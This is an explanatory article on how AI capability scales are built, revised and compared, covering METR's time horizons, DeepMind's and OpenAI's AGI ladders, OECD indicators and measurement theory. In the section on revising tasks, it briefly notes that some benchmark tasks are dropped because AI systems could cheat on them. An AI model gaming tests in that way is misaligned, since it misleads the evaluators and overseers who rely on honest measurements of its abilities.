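# Provisional scales of AI capability: how they are made, revised and compared over time

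## What a capability scale is and what can change in it

A capability scale is a published scheme that ranks or scores AI systems by what they can do. AI companies, independent evaluators and international bodies have issued many since 2023. Companies tie safety commitments to them, forecasters extrapolate their trends, and news reports cite them as evidence of AI progress. Most are provisional. Their makers call them beta versions or starting points and later revise them, so a newer score may differ from an older one because AI improved or because the scale changed.

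In January 2026, for example, the "time horizon" of GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI had released the previous August, rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The model was the same, but METR, the research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that produced both figures, had changed the scale. METR tests what AI systems can do unaided, and it published the higher figure in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

The minutes in these figures are human working time. METR has skilled professionals and AI systems attempt the same software tasks, records how long the people take, and estimates the task length at which a given AI system will succeed half the time. That length is the system's 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can keep working, and AI systems are typically several times faster than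 people on the tasks they complete.

### Four kinds of scale

A *ladder* is a short series of ordered levels, each described in words. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) summarises OpenAI's ladder, which runs from Chatbots at Level 1 to Organizations at Level 5. To place a system on a ladder, somebody reads the descriptions and decides which one fits.

A *profile* keeps abilities apart and gives each its own score, with no overall level. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed one for Google DeepMind with ten faculties, among them perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms. It might beat 99% of the people at reasoning and 30% at learning, and both numbers would stand. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable and as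 general as people, though the term has several rival definitions.)

A *measured quantity* is a single number calculated from test results, such as METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one figure. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the drawback is that the index has no everyday unit such as minutes.

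A *threshold* is a capability level at which some duty or right begins under a company's policy or a contract. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The only result is whether a system has reached the threshold. People can set a threshold on any of the other kinds of scale: at a rung of a ladder, a minimum score in a profile or a number of minutes.

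The main scales so far, in order of appearance:

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (thresholds).
- November 2023: Google DeepMind proposes Levels of AGI (a ladder).
- December 2023: OpenAI issues the Preparedness Framework in a beta version (thresholds) and revises it in April 2025.
- July 2024: OpenAI's five levels become public (a ladder).
- March 2025: METR introduces the time horizon (a measured quantity).
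- June 2025: the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, releases beta AI Capability Indicators (a profile in which each score is a rung on a ladder).
- Later in 2025: Epoch AI launches its Capabilities Index (a measured quantity).
- January 2026: METR moves to Time Horizon 1.1.
- March 2026: Burnell and colleagues publish their ten faculties (a profile).
- November 2026: METR brings out its next update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

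### What the numbers allow

The levels on a capability scale are usually numbered, but the arithmetic that can validly be done with those numbers depends on the type of scale, as the psychologist S. S. Stevens explained in the 1940s. In his classification, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, the hardness of minerals is ordinal because scratching one mineral with another shows only which is harder. Length is a ratio scale, on which one thing can be twice as long as another.

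An ordinal scale ranks levels without measuring the distance between them. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, defines such a scale by the rule that any relabelling which keeps the order also keeps the meaning. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 could equally be labelled 1, 2, 10 and 11. With the first set of labels, the step from the second level to the third is as large as the step from the third to the fourth. With the second set, it is eight times as large. Because both sets are equally valid, the sizes of the two steps can't be compared, and rising one level a year doesn't show that a system is progressing steadily.

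Averages of levels have the same problem. Presgraves's own scale measures how far AI systems act on their own initiative. He gives each system a level from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, then averages the seven. For systems in active use, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) gets 2.29 and Apple's assistant Siri gets 1.71. Relabelling level 4 as 10 and level 5 as 11 keeps the levels in the same order, but it raises Claude Code's average to 3.14 and leaves Siri's unchanged. The gap more than doubles, although nothing new has been learned about either system. Presgraves calls the separate scores the meaningful output, and it is safer to read his results that way.

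An interval scale falls between an ordinal and a ratio scale. Differences on it have a size, but its zero is arbitrary. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, uses an interval scale for capability. It gives each model one number, estimated from its scores across many benchmarks, with an arbitrary origin and unit. Readers can therefore check whether one model is further ahead of a second than the second is of a third, but they can't conclude that one model is twice as capable as another.

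A scale needs a true zero to support claims such as "twice as much". Temperatures in kelvin and in rankine differ only by a constant factor, so the ratio between two temperatures is the same on both scales. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses this property as the basis for a check on AI scores. The check is to measure the same AI systems against two different reference machines, meaning the models that serve as yardsticks. If the two sets of scores are proportional, the scale may be a ratio scale, but if they fit a line with an offset, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, it is not.

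METR measures time horizons in minutes of human time, which is a ratio scale, so a horizon of 60 minutes is twice one of 30. It does not follow that a system with twice the horizon is twice as capable. METR's usual model assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing the relationship to curve, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

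A more basic difficulty, which Perrier raises, is that placing systems on a single line assumes they have a single order. If one system is better at coding and another at translation, there may be no such order. This is probably the best argument for profiles, and it applies to both ladders and measured quantities.

### The five parts that people revise

Every scale depends on an operationalization, the rule that turns a concept such as general intelligence into something people can test. The scale's maker can revise up to five parts of this rule: the concept, the level boundaries, the tasks, the human baseline and the statistical method.

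A scale's concept is what its scores are supposed to mean. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, sets out several theories of capability and notes that the resulting constructs "are not directly comparable". A system's average score on a test is one construct, and its mastery of a chosen list of skills is another. Presgraves changed his concept after the first version of his scale. Version 0.1.0 had one level per dimension for self-directed behaviour. Version 0.2.0 has two, one for a system at work for a user and one for a system that nobody is using, because many agents show a lot of initiative during a task and none between tasks. Scoring earlier systems again under a new version of a scale is called re-estimation. Presgraves re-estimated all six of his systems from the evidence he already had, and several ratings changed.

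Level boundaries can move while every question stays the same. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define the level of a question by the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

A question that one person in a thousand gets right is at level 3 if the base *B* is 10, and at about level 4.3 if the base is 5. Romero and colleagues estimate the base for each ability from human test results, so better human data could shift all the levels at once. A measured quantity has no levels, but METR's results similarly depend on its choice of a 50% success rate. Figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours at that rate. At an 80% success rate, the same test results give between one and two hours.

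Tasks change most often, usually because a test has become saturated, meaning that the best systems nearly always pass it and it no longer separates them. METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger collection as "nearly saturated". By May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Some tasks are dropped because their instructions were confusing, their automatic scoring had errors, or AI systems could cheat on them.

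The human baseline is measured human performance on the same tasks, and it depends on the reference population, the people who supply it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Romero and colleagues want a baseline for everyone alive, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that have been tested. An AI system giving the same answers could be below "human level" relative to METR's population and far above it relative to the world population.

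Even with the same people, the measured length of a task depends on how the evaluator treats failed attempts. METR averages the times of the successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, also taking failed attempts into account, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. If some people work for hours and fail, the task is longer than the successful times suggest, and an AI system that solves it deserves more credit. The doubling time (how long the horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, so this choice matters much more for a claim about one model than for a claim about the trend.

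That leaves the statistical method, the step from raw passes and failures to a published score. For a task that takes people time *t*, METR models an AI system's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the system's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the results. Until March 2026 its software also contained a term that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while the tasks, the human times and the AI systems' answers all stayed the same.

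None of these five revisions is a change in the system tested. Presgraves's records contain both sorts of change, nine days apart. On 7 July 2026 he re-estimated his six systems from old evidence, which was a change of scale. On 16 July he raised one rating of Airi, a companion program, from 3 to 4 because of features that had shipped in June, which was a change of system. (He develops Airi himself and was the only rater, so the higher rating calls for some caution.)

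The distinction is harder to draw for the software around a model. An AI agent is a model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the model and scaffold together, since that is what people use. They accept that the same model will seem more intelligent inside a better scaffold, much as a person might with a calculator. On this view, an evaluator who changes the scaffold changes both the test and the thing being tested. METR changed both its testing software and its tasks in January 2026. It ran several models on the old and new software and concluded that the software change explained a fairly small share of the changes in its figures. It attributed most of the rest to the new tasks and to random noise between runs.

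## Drawing up a ladder of levels

Anyone who draws up a ladder has to decide what counts as an achievement, how many axes to use, where one level ends and the next begins, and what evidence to use when placing a system. Google DeepMind and OpenAI drew up the two best-known ladders very differently. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI, then sets out DeepMind's ladder and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders drew up its five levels, which the company presented at a staff meeting in July 2024. The levels became public through the press, after a spokesman described them to Bloomberg, whose report TechCentral republished.

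### What counts as an achievement

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the nine definitions. The first is to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" violates this principle because it requires a machine to have a mind, and there is no agreed way to detect one. Mark Gubrud's definition violates it too. His 1997 article on military technology, which was the first to use the term AGI, required systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Modern language models do well without learning as people do, so resemblance to a brain seems unnecessary.

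Another principle restricts the ladder to cognitive tasks. A robot body would make a system more general, but a system can reach AGI without one. The principle therefore excludes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus once proposed as a test of AGI. A system does need the metacognitive abilities to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help.

Morris and colleagues also want to rate systems by their potential, whether or not they are deployed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but the law or public opinion might keep a system from doing work it is capable of. That would not change its level on DeepMind's ladder. They also call for ecological validity, which means choosing tasks that people value in real life, including social and artistic ones, even if they are hard to score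 automatically.

These last two principles conflict, as the paper's rating of the image generator DALL-E 2 shows. Morris and colleagues rate it Expert, the third of their five levels, because its pictures are better than most people can draw. They add that in practice it may only be Competent, one level lower, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best work. They conclude that a good benchmark would measure deployed performance, which is hard to reconcile with rating systems on their potential. Anyone building a ladder has to state before testing starts whether testers may use expert prompting.

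OpenAI's levels became public in two wordings. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the short definitions from a company document that Bloomberg reproduced, and Bloomberg's report describes most of the levels more fully.

| Level | Company document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI of the kind available in 2024, which can converse |
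| 2: Reasoners | human-level problem-solving | solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | systems that can take actions | can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | can come up with new innovations |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | the same |

The two wordings set different standards. A program that books one restaurant table takes an action but doesn't work for several days. A system that checks an inventor's calculations aids in invention without coming up with anything new. The levels also describe different kinds of achievement. Reasoning is an ability, acting for days on someone's behalf is a way of working, and an innovation is a result. DeepMind's levels all measure performance compared with people's, so it is much clearer why one ranks above another.

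### One axis or several

Some of the nine definitions relied on breadth alone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt almost any task. Morris and colleagues object that a model which writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't general enough to count as AGI. Their second principle is therefore that a scale of AGI needs both generality and performance, and their grid has an axis for each. Its percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill.

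| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculators, compilers | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
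| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none yet |

With two axes, AlphaFold can be at Level 5 and ChatGPT at Level 1 without contradiction. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else, so any ranking of the two on a single scale would be arbitrary.

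Autonomy gets a ladder of its own, which describes how much of a task people hand over:

- **Level 0, no AI:** a person does everything.
- **Level 1, tool:** a person controls the task and automates small parts of it, for example with a grammar checker.
- **Level 2, consultant:** AI does substantial work when a person calls on it, such as summarising a set of documents.
- **Level 3, collaborator:** people and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals.
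- **Level 4, expert:** AI leads, and people give guidance or do subtasks.
- **Level 5, agent:** AI works fully autonomously.

Morris and colleagues expect rising capability to "unlock" higher autonomy levels. Level 4 becomes likely with Expert AGI, for instance, and Level 5 with Virtuoso AGI. But people may still prefer a lower level for teaching, exams or safety, or because they enjoy doing the work. Each autonomy level also has its own risks, from loss of skill at Level 1 to concentration of power at Level 5. Because the two ladders are separate, a company can give a system more freedom to act without implying that the system has become more capable.

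OpenAI put capability and autonomy on one axis. The step from Reasoners to Agents is largely an increase in autonomy, and the step from Agents to Innovators is mostly an increase in capability. DeepMind's paper has a separate autonomy ladder, which Axios overlooked when it remarked in 2024 that neither company's five levels referred to AI acting on its own initiative. The remark is fair for DeepMind's performance levels.

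Two axes may still be too few, since the general column combines all cognitive abilities into one rating. DeepMind's later framework, which Burnell and colleagues present as a further step from Levels of AGI, separates them into ten faculties.

### Where the boundaries lie

DeepMind's percentile boundaries are less exact than they look, because the group of people used for comparison changes from task to task. For writing in English, the group is adults who are literate and fluent in the language. For recognising objects in a photograph it is nearly everybody, and for proving new theorems it is a small profession. "Competent" is therefore a modest standard in some tasks and a very high one in others. The lowest boundary is even less exact, because a system that is far better than an unskilled person but worse than the median skilled adult fits neither the Level 1 nor the Level 2 description.

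The boundary on the other axis, generality, is less settled. Morris and colleagues require a system to reach a level's performance standard on "most" cognitive tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, they say a system should pass the majority of a future benchmark, and in a footnote they suggest "a very high percentage", though probably less than 100%, since people also have gaps and still count as generally intelligent. To show that a system has not reached a level, they think it is enough to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These rules can give different results for a system that passes 80% or 95% of tasks, which is where a dispute about AGI is most likely to arise. Morris and colleagues call the right proportion an open research question.

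OpenAI's boundaries consist of words alone. Axios warned that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI itself, in which case the companies had only moved their hand-waving to new terms. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noticed that AGI, the company's stated goal, appears nowhere on the list. She could not tell whether OpenAI would announce it at Level 4, at Level 5 or at some later Level 6, and superintelligence had no place on the ladder either. (The question had money in it, because OpenAI's licences to Microsoft then covered only technology that came before AGI.)

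OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a partial answer in a Bloomberg interview in January 2025. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him as saying of the levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He hoped the levels would give a more specific idea of where AI stood than a yes or no on AGI. This is a reasonable defence of having levels, but it doesn't help decide where one level ends.

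Another objection is that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), and much other coverage presented them as steps towards human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: a mind like ours that runs much faster, a mind of much higher quality, and a large group of lesser minds that together outperform any person. A system that does the work of an organisation looks like the third form. One that makes inventions beyond the ability of human inventors might be the second. Even a Reasoner could be the first, if it matches someone with a doctorate and answers in seconds.

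Each level might require only parity with people, so an AI organisation would have to be only as good as a human one. This answers the objection if the organisation is a grocery shop or a taxi firm. But such businesses often run without anyone who has a doctorate, so Level 5 could be easier to reach than Level 2, and the order of the ladder would no longer make sense. If "organisation" means an aircraft manufacturer, the order is more plausible, but no single person can do that work, so the objection stands. OpenAI's one-line definition allows both readings. I expect this problem in any ladder whose levels name kinds of work, because each kind has easy and hard cases.

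Some newer ladders have numeric gates, meaning minimum scores that a system must reach to enter a level. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) takes its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they use. On this scale, a Level 1 system must handle at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions shift slightly. At Level 2 it must keep improving itself for seven straight days in at least one domain. Level 3, "Baby AGI", requires improvement in several domains at or above a set rate, κ*, which the evaluator has to publish before the audit period starts. Publishing the rate in advance is a good safeguard because nobody can then choose it to suit a result. The gates are defaults that particular fields may tighten, so a later Level 3 could be harder to reach than an earlier one.

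Numeric gates also require a rule for combining abilities. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which uses related levels, a system must pass in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. If *F_f* is the system's score in family *f* and *θ_f,ℓ* is the gate for level *ℓ* in that family, the basic condition is

F_f ≥ θ_f,ℓ for every family f

Each *F_f* is itself the lowest score across all the sets of tests in its family. One weak family therefore keeps the whole system's rating low, however strong the others are, whereas DeepMind's "most tasks" rule lets strengths outweigh some weaknesses. Presgraves's Autonomous Agency Scale doesn't need a rule for combining scores if readers treat its seven levels separately.

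### What evidence places a system

Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of September 2023 by judgement. They rated ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that depend on getting facts right. This made them Level 1, "Emerging AGI", overall. Morris and colleagues describe these placements as approximate and recommend that the documentation for each new model give the whole mixture of levels. The mixture deserves more attention than the single level because later readers need it to check the placement or redo it under a different rule.

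To place systems on the levels more firmly, Morris and colleagues call for a "living benchmark", a collection of tasks that keeps growing. No one can list everything a general intelligence might do, so the benchmark needs a procedure for generating and agreeing on new tasks. It would test language, logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the learning of new skills, and would include open-ended tasks that people must assess. They did not build it because they thought the work was too complex for one paper and needed other organisations and disciplines.

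A living benchmark makes it harder to train a system for the test, but a system can drop a level without having changed if testers add tasks that it fails. The human standard can also change. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, but they lean towards allowing it for some tasks. For example, a self-driving car should arguably be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. As those aids improve, the car will have to drive better to reach the same level.

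OpenAI's placements have come from its executives' statements. At a staff meeting in July 2024, they said the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, and demonstrated a research project with GPT-4 that OpenAI believed showed new skills approaching human reasoning. According to TechCentral's copy of the report, the levels were a work in progress, and OpenAI might adjust them after hearing from employees, investors and its board.

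That September the company released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), Altman told an audience that o1 was taking OpenAI to the beginning of Level 2, and that Level 3 would follow "relatively quickly". About two weeks later, he told a developer conference that OpenAI had "clearly" reached Level 2 with o1, according to a transcript of the video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*. Altman mentioned no test in either quoted remark, so outsiders can't tell whether he had new evidence or was just speaking more loosely.

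The video's maker tried to check the claim and found that the result depended on the test. A mathematician had received a correct proof from the smaller o1-mini in 43 seconds and thought it more elegant than the human one. On SciCode, where models write programs for real research problems, o1-preview scored 7.7%. He considered SciCode a better test for Level 4 than for Level 2, which shows how much freedom an assessor has when the levels don't specify tasks. He also suggested asking whether it had become easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 passes and an educated adult fails than one that the adult passes and o1 fails. The answer depends on who writes the problems, and people still did better than the models on Simple Bench, a test he had written himself.

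Altman had said at the developer conference that OpenAI used levels because the word AGI had become overloaded. By September 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, was using the word again. He told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) doesn't mention the five levels.

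OpenAI did give the same model a definite place on another of its scales. Astra was the first model it designated as reaching the "critical" cybersecurity threshold of its Preparedness Framework, and it had delayed the release to add safety tests. The difference is probably that OpenAI had to decide about the threshold because its own policy attaches precautions to it, whereas no comparable duty depends on whether Astra is an Agent or an Innovator.

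### Keeping the numbers and changing the words

Both ladders resemble the levels of driving automation, and Morris and colleagues name these as their model. They hoped that levels of AGI would do for AI what the driving levels had done for vehicles, where a shared set of terms made it easier to discuss policy and progress. (This is their sixth principle: to describe the path to AGI and not just its end.) The driving levels come from J3016, a document of the engineering association SAE International, and they divide the work between driver and machine:

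- **Level 0:** the driver does all the driving.
- **Level 1:** the machine either steers or controls speed.
- **Level 2:** the machine does both, and the driver supervises.
- **Level 3:** the machine does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person takes over on request.
- **Level 4:** the machine needs nobody to take over under those conditions.
- **Level 5:** the machine can drive wherever a human driver could.

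SAE published J3016 in 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. All four editions use the same six level numbers, but the wording changed. The 2016 edition renamed Level 4 from "high automation" to "high driving automation". It also replaced the "driving modes" that limited a machine's use with the "operational design domain", the conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, for which the manufacturer designed the machine. The 2021 edition, which SAE prepared with the International Organization for Standardization, introduced the name "driver support" for systems at Levels 1 and 2 and added definitions for remote driving and remote assistance. Because the numbers stayed the same, readers can still roughly understand a regulation or news report that mentions Level 3 years later, though they need to know the edition to find the precise meaning.

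J3016 is a poor model for a capability scale in one respect, because its levels record the role the manufacturer designed a system for, not how well it drives. A bad Level 4 system is still at Level 4. SAE also states that the levels don't imply an order in which products will reach the market. Since the levels describe roles, their closest equivalent in DeepMind's paper is the autonomy ladder. Morris and colleagues would probably put a Level 5 self-driving car at Level 5 on the performance grid too, but for a different reason. They suspect that the public will only accept such cars if they drive better than any human.

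DeepMind's ladder has followed the SAE pattern so far. The first version appeared in November 2023, followed by revisions in January, May and June 2024 and in September 2025. A revision added Gemini to the Emerging AGI cell, since Google only released it in December 2023, but the accompanying text still dates the assessment to September 2023. In the note to the latest version, Morris and colleagues say they renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and changed the title slightly to meet the rules of the conference that had published the paper. They mention no change to the percentiles. An older statement about "Virtuoso AGI" and a newer one about "Exceptional AGI" therefore refer to the same level, so the level number is safer to quote than the name.

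### Placing a system of December 2026

The leading AI systems of December 2026 can prove major theorems but still fail some visual questions that most people find easy. Such a system's level on DeepMind's ladder depends first on whether it is rated in the narrow or the general column. As a narrow system for proving theorems, it could be at Level 5 if it has proved results that no mathematician had managed to prove. If the task is mathematical research as a whole, which includes choosing problems worth solving, the proofs alone don't show that it outperforms every mathematician.

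In the general column the difficulty is the word "most". Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The system reaches the median skilled adult on 94 of them and the 90th percentile on 70, and the six it fails are all visual. These figures are invented, but they show how much the unsettled rule matters:

| Rule for reaching a level | Resulting level |
|---|---|
| pass more than half of the tasks | 3, Expert AGI |
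| pass at least 90% | 2, Competent AGI |
| pass at least 95% | below 2 |
| fail no more than a few tasks that people can typically do | below 2, if six is too many |

On a strict reading of the last two rules, the system would not even reach Level 1, because an unskilled adult can answer easy visual questions. Morris and colleagues are unlikely to intend that. They put ChatGPT at Level 1 despite its many failures, so they seem to use Level 1 for any general system that falls short of Level 2.

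The result also depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. Counting objects, reading a clock and following a line through a tangle could be three tasks or one task called vision. If they are one task, the system fails only one item and easily passes under a 95% rule. Percentile thresholds are also hard to meet on tasks where people rarely make mistakes. If the median adult gets 99 out of 100 easy pictures right, a system that gets 96 right is below the 50th percentile and so not Competent at that task.

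I think Level 2 is the most defensible rating if the system's failures are few and scattered, since Morris and colleagues allow for gaps like those people have. Level 1 is easier to defend if the system fails at whole kinds of visual tasks that almost every adult can do. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* would give a firmer result if its tests included a visual family, because failing that family would keep the system from reaching the level however well it did at mathematics.

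The theorems don't fully settle the system's level on OpenAI's ladder. They are strong evidence for Level 2, at least in mathematics, and the visual failures count against it only if looking at a picture is "basic problem-solving". Proofs are no evidence for Level 3, which depends on whether the system can act for a user, and for how long. A new proof seems enough for Level 4 under both wordings if a theorem counts as an invention. The system might then meet Level 4 without having been shown to meet Level 3, and the published definitions don't specify whether a system must pass the levels in order. If it must, this system is at Level 2 until somebody tests it as an agent; otherwise it is at Level 4.

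## Rating AI systems against human abilities

A profile scores each ability separately, so nobody has to decide what "most tasks" means. A system that proves theorems but misreads clocks scores high in mathematics and low in vision. Whoever draws up the profile still has to decide which abilities to list, how to test them and which people to compare the system with.

Three projects have answered these questions differently. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (June 2025) rate nine abilities, each on its own five-level scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) awards up to 10 percentage points for each of ten abilities and adds them up, so that 100% means AGI. DeepMind's framework (Burnell and colleagues, March 2026) proposes giving a system a percentile within a human sample on each of ten faculties.

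### Choosing the abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues derived their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are related. Psychologists built it from a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow ones, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

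*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, argues that this origin has an advantage. Psychologists settled the list of abilities beforehand, so nobody can drop the ones a system lacks without openly declaring a revision. The advantage doesn't extend to how Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests and weighted the results, because they made those choices with AI in mind.

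The OECD wanted a scale that would help governments think about work and schools. Labour economists usually study tasks, but a modern economy has thousands of them, and a single task may need several abilities that AI has mastered to different degrees. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a short list of abilities is easier to understand than thousands of tasks. Burnell and colleagues drew more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight of their ten faculties are basic building blocks, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

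The three lists overlap less than their similar lengths suggest:

| Area | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | language | reading and writing | part of perception and generation |
| Knowledge and memory | knowledge, learning and memory | general knowledge; working memory; long-term storage; long-term retrieval | memory; learning |
| Reasoning | problem solving | on-the-spot reasoning; mathematics | reasoning; problem solving; executive functions |
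| Senses | vision | visual processing; auditory processing | perception |
| Attention and self-monitoring | metacognition and critical thinking | no separate score | attention; metacognition |
| Social skill | social interaction | spread over knowledge, reasoning and vision | social cognition |
| Creativity | creativity | no separate score | no separate score |
| Speed | no separate score | speed | measured alongside the faculties |
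| Physical skill | manipulation; robotic intelligence | excluded | part of generation |

Memory accounts for three of the ten abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 list but only one on Burnell and colleagues' list. This difference alone makes a system that forgets everything between conversations look much worse on the 2025 list.

A list based on human abilities may also fit machines badly. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties won't matter for AI, and they note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distance with lasers. Reading also differs, because a person has to see or touch a text, while a language model receives it directly. They count this direct input as a form of perception and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

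The OECD's experts also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release and published in a separate technical volume. It would have fit poorly with the other nine scales, which describe what AI can do, because there is no agreed way to tell from a system's performance whether it is conscious.

### Writing levels and finding tests

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked with the OECD on the scales. On each scale, Level 1 describes problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, and Level 5 describes every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between are ordered by difficulty for AI, and each is meant to differ in kind from the one below. A new technique could make this order wrong by solving a Level 4 problem before a Level 3 one.

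To rate AI on a scale, the experts looked for the highest level at which it performed robustly and reliably. They often had benchmarks for the middle levels but often had to estimate the upper levels without them. In late 2024 another 25 researchers reviewed the work, some judging the whole framework and others the scale in their own field. By the OECD's count, more than 50 experts took part over five years, including the 32 who wrote the technical chapters.

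An OECD rating describes the state of the art across all AI, including language models, robots and older rule-based programs, so no single system needs to have all the abilities. The OECD suggests that Level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but nine systems could each reach Level 5 on a different scale without any of them being general.

A similar confusion arose over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive joined OpenAI's president in saying that AGI had arrived, and within days OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, and that OpenAI had used Astra only to formalise and verify it. The proof therefore couldn't count towards Astra's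 score.

Burnell and colleagues want tests in place of expert estimates. Their protocol has three stages:

1. **Test the system** on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty, vary in format, and range from easy to very hard for people. They should also be private, so that no system has trained on the answers, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
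2. **Test people** on the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. **Build the profile** by working out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty.

Evaluators have to turn many task results into one score per faculty before the third stage. Burnell and colleagues suggest either combining the results directly or fitting a statistical model such as item response theory, which estimates ability and task difficulty together.

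They also ask evaluators to report how uncertain each score is, and name three main sources of that uncertainty. Poor prompts or a narrow choice of tasks can make the results uninformative. A test may measure something other than the intended faculty, which is a problem of *construct validity*. AI systems are also partly random, so a system may pass a task once and fail it the next time.

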